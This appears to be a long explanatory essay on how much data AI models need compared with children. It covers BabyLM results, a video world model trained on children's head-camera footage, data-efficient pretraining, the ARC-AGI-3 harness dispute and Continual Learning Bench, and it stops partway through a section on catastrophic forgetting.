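| What is counted | Child | Model | Model / child |
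|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million by age 12 | 27 trillion (Qwen3) | 270,000 |
| Bytes of text and vision | 115 trillion by age 4 | 144 trillion (Qwen3) | 1.25 |
| Hours of seeing | 16,000 by age 4 | 1 million (V-JEPA 2) | about 60 |

The arithmetic behind the byte count is correct, but the count treats every byte as equally informative. A child's view barely changes in a tenth of a second, so most of the 115 trillion bytes add little information. Text is much denser because a writer has already picked out what matters. Children born blind also learn to speak, so visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words. The byte count is a better argument about physical understanding, where a language model has no equivalent of the child's experience.

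A forecaster should therefore measure data in words for language and in hours of video for vision, and should compare a model and a child on the same skill. Researchers have made such comparisons for both language and vision.

### The BabyLM Challenge

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, participants try to train the best model they can on a fixed amount of text. The main track, Strict, allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Participants can use the organisers' collection, which includes speech to children, dialogue, film subtitles, children's stories and a simplified version of Wikipedia, or choose their own text within the limit.

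At first, teams could train on the same text as many times as they liked. In the 2024 contest, more passes improved the results, so the organisers limited total exposure in 2025. Models can now train on at most 100 million words in the Strict-Small track and 1 billion in the Strict track, counting repeats, which in most cases means ten passes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the organisers' two reasons for the limit. A child might replay a memory but does not experience everything hundreds of times, and unlimited passes favour teams with more computers.

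The best-known test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "The cats drink milk" and "The cats drinks milk". The model gets a point if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Other tests check whether a model has common-sense knowledge, whether it can track what is in several boxes as someone moves things between them, and whether people read more slowly at words to which it assigns a low probability. The organisers keep some tests secret until two weeks before the deadline, so that teams can't tune their models to those tests.

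Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the most popular approach was to order the training text, often from easy to hard, to imitate a child's curriculum. The most effective entries instead changed the model's design or training objective. One winning model learned by restoring hidden words in several steps, and another had a network split into parts that specialise.

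The 2025 contest also tested two common explanations for why children need so few words. One is that children can see what people are talking about, but no entry in the track that paired text with images beat the organisers' own models. The other is that children get feedback when they speak. In a new interaction track, a larger model could correct or score what the small model wrote, and one winner used this feedback for reinforcement learning. But no entry in that track beat the best models in the Strict track, which had no larger model to learn from. Few teams entered either track, so these results are weak evidence against the explanations. They do show that nobody has yet found an easy way to use images or feedback to greatly reduce the number of words a model needs.

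For 2026, the organisers merged both tracks into the main ones and added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese. They scheduled the workshop for late October 2026, so the 2025 findings are the latest full results.

### How close the small models come to people

Bazin and colleagues compared the best entries with human scores on BLiMP. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and the combined judgements of 20 adults score 96%.

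These two scores give a rough idea of how many times more words a model needs than a child to reach the same level of skill. Ten times as much text reduced GPT-BERT's error rate from 19% to 14%. If every further factor of ten reduced errors by the same proportion, a model would need about 1.3 billion words to reach 90% accuracy, or 13 times as many as a child has heard by age 12. To reach 96%, it would need about 1.3 trillion, or 13,000 times as many. Extrapolating from two points can't establish either number, but it shows how much the ratio depends on the level of skill chosen. For ordinary grammar, a ratio of 270,000 is probably far too high.

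However, GPT-BERT's result overstates how well the model learns from limited data, for two reasons. First, it was trained with more passes over its text than the current rules allow. Versions that followed the limit and predicted text from left to right scored only 71.7% and 79.3%. Second, two thirds of the original model's training text came from outside the BabyLM collection, and half of that outside text was Cosmopedia, a set of texts generated by a larger language model. The contest counts the words in those texts but not the far greater number that the larger model was trained on.

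The small models also do badly on the constructions that linguists find most interesting. On PoSH-Bench, a test of such constructions, a small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It was hardly better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Desai and Nair studied sentences such as "What did the student read?", in which "what" fills the place of the missing object after "read". Children start to show sensitivity to this relation at about 18 months, when they have heard perhaps 3 to 10 million words. Desai and Nair copied part of a model's internal state from one sentence into another to test whether it represents the relation the same way across constructions. It partly did, but the model needed far more text than a child.

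One possible explanation is that children are born with knowledge of grammar that models lack. Desai and Nair argue for built-in biases that are specific to language. Bazin and colleagues say the results show neither that a learner needs such biases nor that it can do without them. They also point out that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Children learn from people talking to them, so if the type of text makes no difference to a model, the model is probably using the words differently from a child.

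Comparisons with large models depend even more on the test. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first contest's winners beat Meta's much larger Llama 2 on the contest's own tests, which mainly measure knowledge of language itself. On EWoK, the test of common-sense knowledge, good models trained on 100 million words score about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Charpentier and colleagues also found that BabyLM models can't reliably do in-context learning, and cite research suggesting that the necessary circuits appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Unlike a model trained on 100 million words, a 12-year-old who has heard that many can follow new instructions. This gap matters much more to a forecast of useful work than a few points on a grammar test.

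### A model trained on children's video

In vision, the strongest evidence that a model can learn from a child's experience comes from *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar et al., 2026). The paper's model, BabyZWM, learned from 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children aged about five months to five years. That is about three months of a young child's waking life, and less than a thousandth of the video that V-JEPA 2 trained on.

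The training task uses two frames from a video, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. Each frame consists of 1,024 small patches. The model sees all of the first frame but only 10% of the patches in the second, chosen at random, and has to fill in the rest. Training minimises

the average of ‖f₂ − f̂₂‖²

where f₂ is the real second frame and f̂₂ is the model's prediction. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model needs the few visible patches of the second frame mainly to work out what has moved. It therefore learns to separate how things look from how they move.

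Unlike most self-supervised vision models, BabyZWM needs no extra component trained on labelled examples, because researchers can get answers by making a small change to its input and seeing how its prediction changes. To find the outline of a cup, they move one patch on the cup slightly and have the model predict the next frame. The rest of the cup moves too in the prediction, because the parts of an object moved together in the training videos. The software compares this prediction with one in which nothing was moved, and marks every pixel that shifted as part of the cup.

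Aw and colleagues combine such questions to build harder skills. They get optical flow by tracking how points move between frames. They get depth from the optical flow between two camera views, because near objects shift more than distant ones. They get the outlines of objects by combining hypothetical movements with optical flow.

| Task | How BabyZWM compares |
|---|---|
| Tracking points in real videos | Competitive with the best supervised systems |
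| Tracking points in computer-generated videos | Slightly worse than supervised systems, which trained on such videos |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | Over 90% correct, similar to a supervised system that uses one image but worse than one that uses two |
| Outlining objects | Similar to supervised Mask2Former models, slightly worse than SAM 2 |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves objects | Close to 100% in almost every category, with no supervised system for comparison |

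The results also held with much less varied data. The team trained one version on 132 hours of recordings from a single child, and another on a single pass through one child's recordings, roughly in the order they happened. Both did about as well as the full model on most tasks. Learning from one pass in order is difficult for many neural networks because new material tends to overwrite what they learned earlier. V-JEPA 2 did about as well as BabyZWM on the physics test after its usual training, but much worse when trained on video from the children's cameras, so the choice of method mattered.

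To find out which part of the method was responsible, the researchers varied the training task and the way of getting answers separately. Changing either one made the results worse on every task. With a standard way of reading out its representations, BabyZWM was only about as good as other self-supervised models, so its advantage over them depends on questions that people designed. For example, someone has to work out how to turn "find the object" into a small change and a comparison. This takes no labels, but in an audit of human supervision it would still count as human work needed for each skill.

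The physics tests are also fairly easy, since a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than a picture in which nothing has changed. The model sees only two frames, so the tests can't show whether it knows that a hidden object still exists, which infants learn early. Its predictions are blurry when several outcomes are possible, and it learns no names or categories. Aw and colleagues used supervised systems as a stand-in instead of testing children, since people should find these tasks very easy.

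The study therefore suggests that a ratio of about 60 in hours of video is much too high for basic visual skills, and that a good method might reduce it to one or less. It provides no evidence about the ratio for language, or for anything a child learns by combining seeing with hearing and acting.

### Training with little data and a lot of computing power

AI companies have a reason to reduce the need for data even if they aren't interested in how children learn, because the amount of text on the web grows by only about 3% a year, far more slowly than the computing power used for pretraining. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how well a model can learn from a fixed amount of text if computing power is unlimited.

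The researchers started with 200 million tokens of web text. Training a larger model and repeating the data are the obvious ways to use more computing power, and both eventually made predictions on new text worse because the models memorised details of the training text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier work that found that training for up to four passes over the same text was almost as good as training on new text, with rapidly falling returns after that.

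The team found two remedies. One was much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The other was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text, so their averaged predictions are better than any single model's.

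With weight decay set correctly, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. For models with N billion parameters, the team fitted the curve

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

An infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard model. An ensemble of infinitely many such models would have an estimated loss of 3.17.

To express this as a saving in data, Kim and colleagues calculate how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss:

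multiplier = D′ / D

D is the text the new method used, and D′ is the text the old method would need. They estimate D′ from a curve that describes how the old method's loss falls as data increase:

loss = A / D^α + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and α says how quickly data help. Rearranging the formula gives

multiplier = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/α)

In their experiments, α was about 0.235 and E about 1.9. The losses of 3.75 and 3.17 then give (1.85 / 1.27)^4.26, or about 5.0. The team's more exact calculation gives 5.17. Because returns to data diminish so quickly, reducing the loss by only 15% is equivalent to training on five times as much data.

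The 5.17 multiplier is an estimate for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75, and the best single model had 2.09. Running several models takes more compute than running one, but the team trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement.

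Kim and colleagues also tried some of these methods on a Llama model already trained on a large amount of general text. After further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, an ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of the saving came from better settings, such as smaller batches, which alone raised the average by almost 4 points. Comparing a new method with a poorly tuned baseline exaggerates how much data the method saves.

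Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, tried a different way to use more computing power. An ordinary transformer passes each word through a series of layers with separate parameters. Their version passes it through the same layer again and again:

h(r) = F(h(r−1)), for r = 1, …, R

The model can compute for longer without more parameters to memorise with. On 10 million words, it averaged 45.8% on three tests, compared with 45.1% for the best ordinary model. On 100 million words, a larger version scored 63.9%, compared with 63.5%. Giving the ordinary models as much computation through extra passes made them worse.

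These gains look small compared with the effect of more data. Going from 10 million to 100 million words raised the ordinary model's average by about 18 points. If multiplying the data by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the recursive models' advantage equals the gain from 6 to 10% more text. In a test on 10 million words, results improved up to 16 repetitions of the data and then got slightly worse. Gülbahar and colleagues lacked the resources to train the recursive model at what they expect is its best size for 100 million words, so it may be able to score higher.

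### Does the saving hold at scale?

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the saving remained about fivefold. The fitted curves for the old and new methods had similar values of α and E. If the true values are equal, the saving is the same at any amount of data.

But going from 1.6 billion tokens to Qwen3's 36 trillion means extrapolating by a factor of 22,500, so small errors in the curves matter a great deal. On the standard curve, adding data could reduce the loss at 36 trillion tokens by only about 0.11. A fivefold saving in data would lower it by about 0.03. The team's estimates of E for the different methods range from 1.89 to 1.96, a spread about twice as large as that reduction. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether the saving would hold at the scale of the largest models. A direct test at 100 billion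 tokens would be much more informative than a more precise fit to the small experiments.

Even if the multiplier held, it would only reduce the ratio in words from 270,000 to about 52,000. Reducing the ratio to one would take between seven and eight improvements of this size, and their effects would have to multiply, which they usually don't when the improvements fix the same problem. However, Kim and colleagues got a fivefold improvement from two old and simple techniques, which suggests that developers had not tried very hard to save data while it was plentiful.

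### Does evolution supply the missing data?

One objection to all these comparisons is that a child doesn't start from nothing. Natural selection shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and a newborn inherits the result. If the experience of every ancestor counts as data, people have used far more than any model, and models only appear to need more because the comparisons leave that experience out.

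The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have passed on to children. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, and each can carry 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most about 775 million bytes. The 100 million words a child hears come to about 530 million bytes of text. Even if the entire genome stored information about language, counting it as part of the child's data would only reduce the ratio of the model's data to the child's from 270,000 to about 110,000.

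This doesn't defeat the objection, because a short prior can save much more data than its own length. In Solomonoff's method, the ten-bit program for an alternating string correctly predicts every later digit. Similarly, a few genes that make an infant expect objects to move as wholes might save it thousands of hours of watching. BabyZWM demonstrates this on a small scale. Its developers built in no knowledge of objects, only a training task that emphasises movement and a few simple procedures for querying the model. When they removed that emphasis by hiding equal shares of both frames, the results were much worse. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have wired similar procedures into the brain, and that these would be compact enough to fit in the genome.

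Sutskever accepts much of this for old skills, and told Patel that evolution probably helps people a great deal with vision, hearing and movement. He thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, even though a child that age has spent most of its time at home and has seen little variety. But people also learn recent skills such as mathematics and coding quickly, so he concludes that their advantage is "probably not so much a complicated prior" as a better way of learning in general.

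A rough calculation supports his claim about speed. A pupil who has an hour of mathematics on 180 days a year for 12 years gets 2,160 hours of lessons, or about 19 million words at 150 words a minute. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the ensemble was trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, or about 3 billion words, and then solved 53% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. That is more than 150 times as many words as the pupil heard, not counting the model's earlier training data. The model was small, however, and larger ones do much better. The word count also leaves out the pupil's exercises and corrections.

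The calculation doesn't rule out a role for evolution, though. A pupil learning geometry uses an inherited sense of space, and follows the lesson with an inherited ability to learn language. Teachers have also spent centuries finding explanations that human brains can follow, so the subject as taught is partly adapted to human learners. Language is a disputed case. Sutskever groups it with mathematics and coding, but people have been speaking for much longer than they have been programming, and the results on grammar are compatible with an inherited bias.

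Any general learning method people have must have evolved, since it is part of the brain. So the two sides mainly disagree about whether evolution supplied many separate priors for particular subjects or one method that works for nearly everything. This matters for a forecast because engineers would have to find and build separate priors one at a time, while a single method could reduce the need for data everywhere at once. Sutskever says he has ideas about what the method is but won't discuss them publicly. He also says that neurons may do more computing than people think, which could be an obstacle. In that case, part of the brain's data efficiency would come from using more computing power on each piece of experience, as Kim and colleagues did.

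Researchers could test the two explanations by adding a candidate for the missing ingredient to a model and calculating its data multiplier on an old skill, such as tracking objects, and on a recent one, such as programming. A general method should help with both. BabyZWM's emphasis on movement is an obvious candidate for a specific prior, since it has no clear equivalent in text. Ensembles look more general because they saved data on both web text and mathematics, whereas strong weight decay helped with the web text but not with the further training on mathematics. So far, methods that clearly work on more than one subject have cut the data needed by a factor of about five to twenty, and the largest reductions have come from methods designed for one kind of data.

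## Testing whether a system learns from new experience

The comparisons with children are about what a model learns before anyone uses it. A general unsupervised learner would also have to learn new tasks quickly while in use, and keep what it learned. This is difficult to measure because a model that has read much of the web can often do a task well without learning anything new. Brown and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-3 had learned a task from the examples in its input or only recognized one it had learned in training.

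### Separating learning from old knowledge

Suppose a company has two AI systems answer questions about its sales database for a month. In the last week, the first gets 70% of the questions right and the second gets 50%. The company then gives that week's questions to fresh copies of both systems that have no record of the earlier weeks. If the first still gets 70% and the second gets only 30%, then only the second learned from the earlier weeks. The first scored higher because it was better at the job from the start.

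Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a system from answering them with knowledge it already had. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, gives an example. In the foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another and has to work out the rule. The official test puzzles were private. But when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning matched numbers to the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt neither listed the colours nor mentioned ARC. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times. A private puzzle then requires little new learning, because the model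 has already practised on very similar ones.

A good test should use rules unlike those in any published example and compare the system with a fresh copy that has no experience of the task. It should also limit or count the practice, because otherwise a slow learner can look as good as a fast one. A test of continual learning should also change something partway through, so that the system has to revise some of what it knows and keep the rest. ARC-AGI-3 is strongest on new rules and counting practice, and Continual Learning Bench, from June 2026, is strongest on the comparison with a fresh copy and changes partway through.

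### Games without instructions

Dupoux and colleagues proposed counting how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that test. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a square, and nothing moves until the player does. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. An easy opening level introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them with others.

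The designers tried to avoid anything a player could know from culture or language, such as letters, pictures of keys, or green meaning "go". The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics, and things that pursue goals. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different in kind. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

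To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, for up to about 20 minutes, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person solves them all.

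The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people took. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the AI's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished that level. If people needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, it scores 25%. If it needed 100, it would score 1%, although in practice the testers stop a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the median person. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Thinking is free, because only moves that affect the game count as actions.

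Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and third, and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

A low score can therefore mean that a system takes more actions than people, fails to finish levels, or both. The squaring also makes an improvement in efficiency look bigger than it is. A system that finished every level but always took twice as many actions as people would score 25%, and halving its actions would raise its score to 100%.

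### Eighteen months of progress in six

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. A system would get about this score by finishing only the first level of one game in 13, at human speed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (as rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.16% |
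| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The first three scores are comparable. If Astra finished every level in the third test, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the baseline. It could also have finished some levels in fewer actions than that and left others unfinished.

A typical person would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average is this low because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it. The public games are easier than the private ones, so Astra's 62.7% is probably above what an average participant would get.

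Some of the early difference between people and models may have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in text-based games, included text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, and on these people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. This suggests that the models had trouble with pictures and space, though *DiG-bench* calls the comparison crude because some of the puzzles can't be fully translated into text. However, ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when a team from Duke University gave it better software for handling the game's history. The software would not have helped if the model could not make sense of the grid.

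### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

The dispute about Astra's two scores is over how much of its own thinking a model should be able to remember. The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, gives the model the state of the game and determines what remains in its input when it chooses the next move.

In July, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, had scored only 7.8% on these games. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, summarised long histories so that the model could continue from the summary, a method called compaction.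 On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results with both kinds of harness. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets the model use its developer's features for managing memory. For Astra, these are the two features that OpenAI tested in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

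| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Astra could evidently work out the games, but the Standard harness held it back, mostly by making it write down everything it would need later. TNW also criticises news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier model's 7.8%. The 7.8% comes from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

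ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company's model the same way and that a future AGI should be able to manage with such a simple setup. OpenAI argues that its models are trained to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex let them do so. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that rival developers can't use the adapter and that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization". The second complaint doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which mentions only the two memory features, not any advice about the games.

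The adapter score is more relevant for a forecaster who wants to know whether a system can learn a new game. The people in the test centre could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and the adapter gives Astra the same ability. The Standard score is better for following progress over time or comparing companies. It also rose by more than 60 points in six months, so the trend doesn't depend on which score is used.

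With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. It had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra's notes partly show how it played so efficiently. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what the controls did, and which moves it planned next.

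### What the games leave out

The ARC-AGI-3 result is strong evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules from a little experience. This weakens the claim that models need many examples to learn a new task, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. It doesn't show that the model needs little data overall, because the score doesn't account for what Astra learned in training.

That training may have included a lot of practice on similar games. ARC Prize warned at the launch that a developer could generate imitations of its games and train on them, and OpenAI had six months to study the public ones. Nobody outside the company can check whether it trained on imitations. Practice on other games could not have taught Astra the particular rules of a private game, but it could have taught Astra how to explore, much as children who play many video games get better at learning new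 ones.

The score also leaves out the cost of computing power. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried. ARC Prize also notes that its games are small and predictable and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Later results will add little evidence about the trend, because scores with the adapter can barely improve. The graphs from the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra that thezvi lists in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* don't include ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists scores of 99 to 100% from July for other programs, including one that writes a Python model of each game and plans with it. But the developers reported these scores themselves, and could study the public games in advance. ARC Prize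 has released a program that scores 100% on the same games by replaying human moves.

The largest gap in the test is that it doesn't measure whether a system can remember what happened weeks ago and notice when it no longer applies, as a worker has to. Most attempts by people lasted less than ten minutes, and players don't need anything from one game in the next.

### A sequence of tasks with something to discover

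*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system learns from experience by giving it a long series of related problems. The problems in each series share a hidden structure that the system can find only by working on them. Two or three experts in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience with the early ones should help with the later ones.

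| Task | Length | What experience can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | 19 issues | How the program is organised |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 medical studies | How different factors affect survival |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | What the tables contain and how they store it |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The weaknesses of one opponent |
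| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 forecasts | How demand grows for each product and shop |

In the database task, for example, the system answers questions about product reviews and gets a better score the fewer queries it needs. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. A system that learns these details early can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames some tables and changes the format of some columns, so the system has to find out which parts of its knowledge are still correct.

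In the radio task, only five wide channels are active at first. Four narrow ones begin to appear after 30 scans, and all 13 channels are in use during the last 30 scans. Transmitters can go silent for long periods, so a system that reports only what it detects in the latest scan will miss many of them.

### Measuring the gain

Asawa and colleagues run every system twice on the same problems. The stateful run can use everything from earlier problems, while the stateless run starts fresh each time. They then calculate

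normalised gain = (stateful reward − stateless reward) / (maximum reward − stateless reward)

Suppose a system averages 0.55 with its experience and 0.40 without it, and the maximum is 1. Experience has added 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so the gain is 25%. A model that averages 0.70 in both runs would be more useful, but its gain would be zero. If a system averages 0.35 with its experience and 0.40 without it, the gain is about −8%, which means its memory has made it worse.

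In the database task, Claude Code averaged about 0.55 with its history and 0.21 without it, a gain of 43.6%. No system had a gain close to that in all six tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average gain, 25.4%, with plain in-context learning, which keeps the whole history in the model's input. Asawa and colleagues compared this with systems built to manage memory. With Notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant for each step. ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The table includes the figures from the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, as of late November 2026.

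| Method | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Whole history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
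| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. The best result and the notepad scores support this, but the evidence is weaker for Mem0. When both used GPT-5.4, Mem0 did about as well as keeping the whole history in context, and each had a margin of error of at least 5.9 points. One of the notepad scores also doubled between the paper and the leaderboard, so small differences in this table don't mean much.

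The average also combines tasks with very different results. The reported totals imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history achieved about 71% of the possible gain in sales forecasting, and this task accounts for nearly half of its 25.4% average. No system learned much in the medical task.

The maximum reward stands for perfect performance, which a person might not reach either, and the paper includes no human scores. A gain of 25.4% therefore doesn't mean that the system learns a quarter as well as a person. Snorkel AI is working on human comparisons for some of the tasks.

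The leaderboard still has only the 12 systems from the paper and no models from the second half of 2026, so it can't be used to test the predictions that continual learning would be solved in 2026. The models released in those months scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than their predecessors. Running GPT-6 Astra on Continual Learning Bench would give forecasters one of the most useful new results, because it would show whether learning within a game and learning across a series of tasks improve together.

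### How the agents failed

Some systems gave too much weight to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. After the next score, it decided that this was too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580. A single score influenced its forecasts more than the several years of data it already had on demand in New York.

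Other agents failed to use what they had recorded. One agent in the medical task had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients after each study. By the fifteenth study, it had already seen evidence about many of these groups. But the fifteenth didn't include the measurements that defined 28 of them, so the agent treated those groups as irrelevant and gave the same estimates for all 28. In the database task, agents often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

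Memory sometimes made performance worse. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a profit of about 317 when it started fresh with every hand, but only 115 when it kept notes.

Researchers divide these failures into failures of stability, which means keeping old knowledge that is still useful, and failures of plasticity, which means taking in new knowledge. Asawa and colleagues measure stability by the gain on the first problem after a change, when only earlier experience can help, and plasticity by the gain on the problems that follow. GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no stability. It improved as it saw more problems of the same kind but lost this gain when the conditions changed.

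### Other tests of learning across tasks

Several other benchmarks from 2026 cover parts of the problem that Continual Learning Bench leaves out. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues, uses controlled series of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning to test memory and the ability to combine what a system learned in different tasks. Continual Learning Bench gives a more realistic picture of work in one setting, but a controlled series makes it easier to find out why a system failed, because the designers know which earlier task should have helped. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* itself tests whether agents that do machine-learning research start better, explore differently and get better results after earlier projects. If they did, AI research could speed up without any change to the underlying model.

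*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, follows models for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Average performance closely fits the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β determines the curve's shape. For Claude Opus 4.8, these values are 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93, so its performance rises from about 30% after one hour to 51% after twelve. Progress slows down a lot after the first few hours. A rising curve alone doesn't prove that the model is learning, because more time also allows more attempts. As with the company's database, a fresh copy would have to try the same problem to show how much the earlier hours had helped.

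Agents still struggle with longer chains of work. *MemoryArena* (2026) tests them on shopping, travel planning, research, mathematics and physics over linked sessions in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Success rates were low, and stayed low when the researchers switched to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Such results measure a whole system, not just a model. *SCLATE* (2026) describes software for running ten models with several harnesses and memory systems on the same tasks, and reports that models differ widely in how well they use the same harness and memory. As in the dispute over Astra, the result depends on the combination of model, harness and memory, so a low score may improve quickly when someone finds a better one.

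### Catastrophic forgetting

All of these systems keep their weights fixed and store new experience as text. An alternative is to continue training the model as it works, but ordinary training on new material can destroy old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers lost this ability while learning to add two.

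A network with only two weights shows why it happens. Suppose its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights are 1. For the input (1, 1), it gives 2, which is correct. Now a developer trains it only on a second fact, that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Since x₂ is zero, training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The network now gets the second fact right, but gives 4 for the first.

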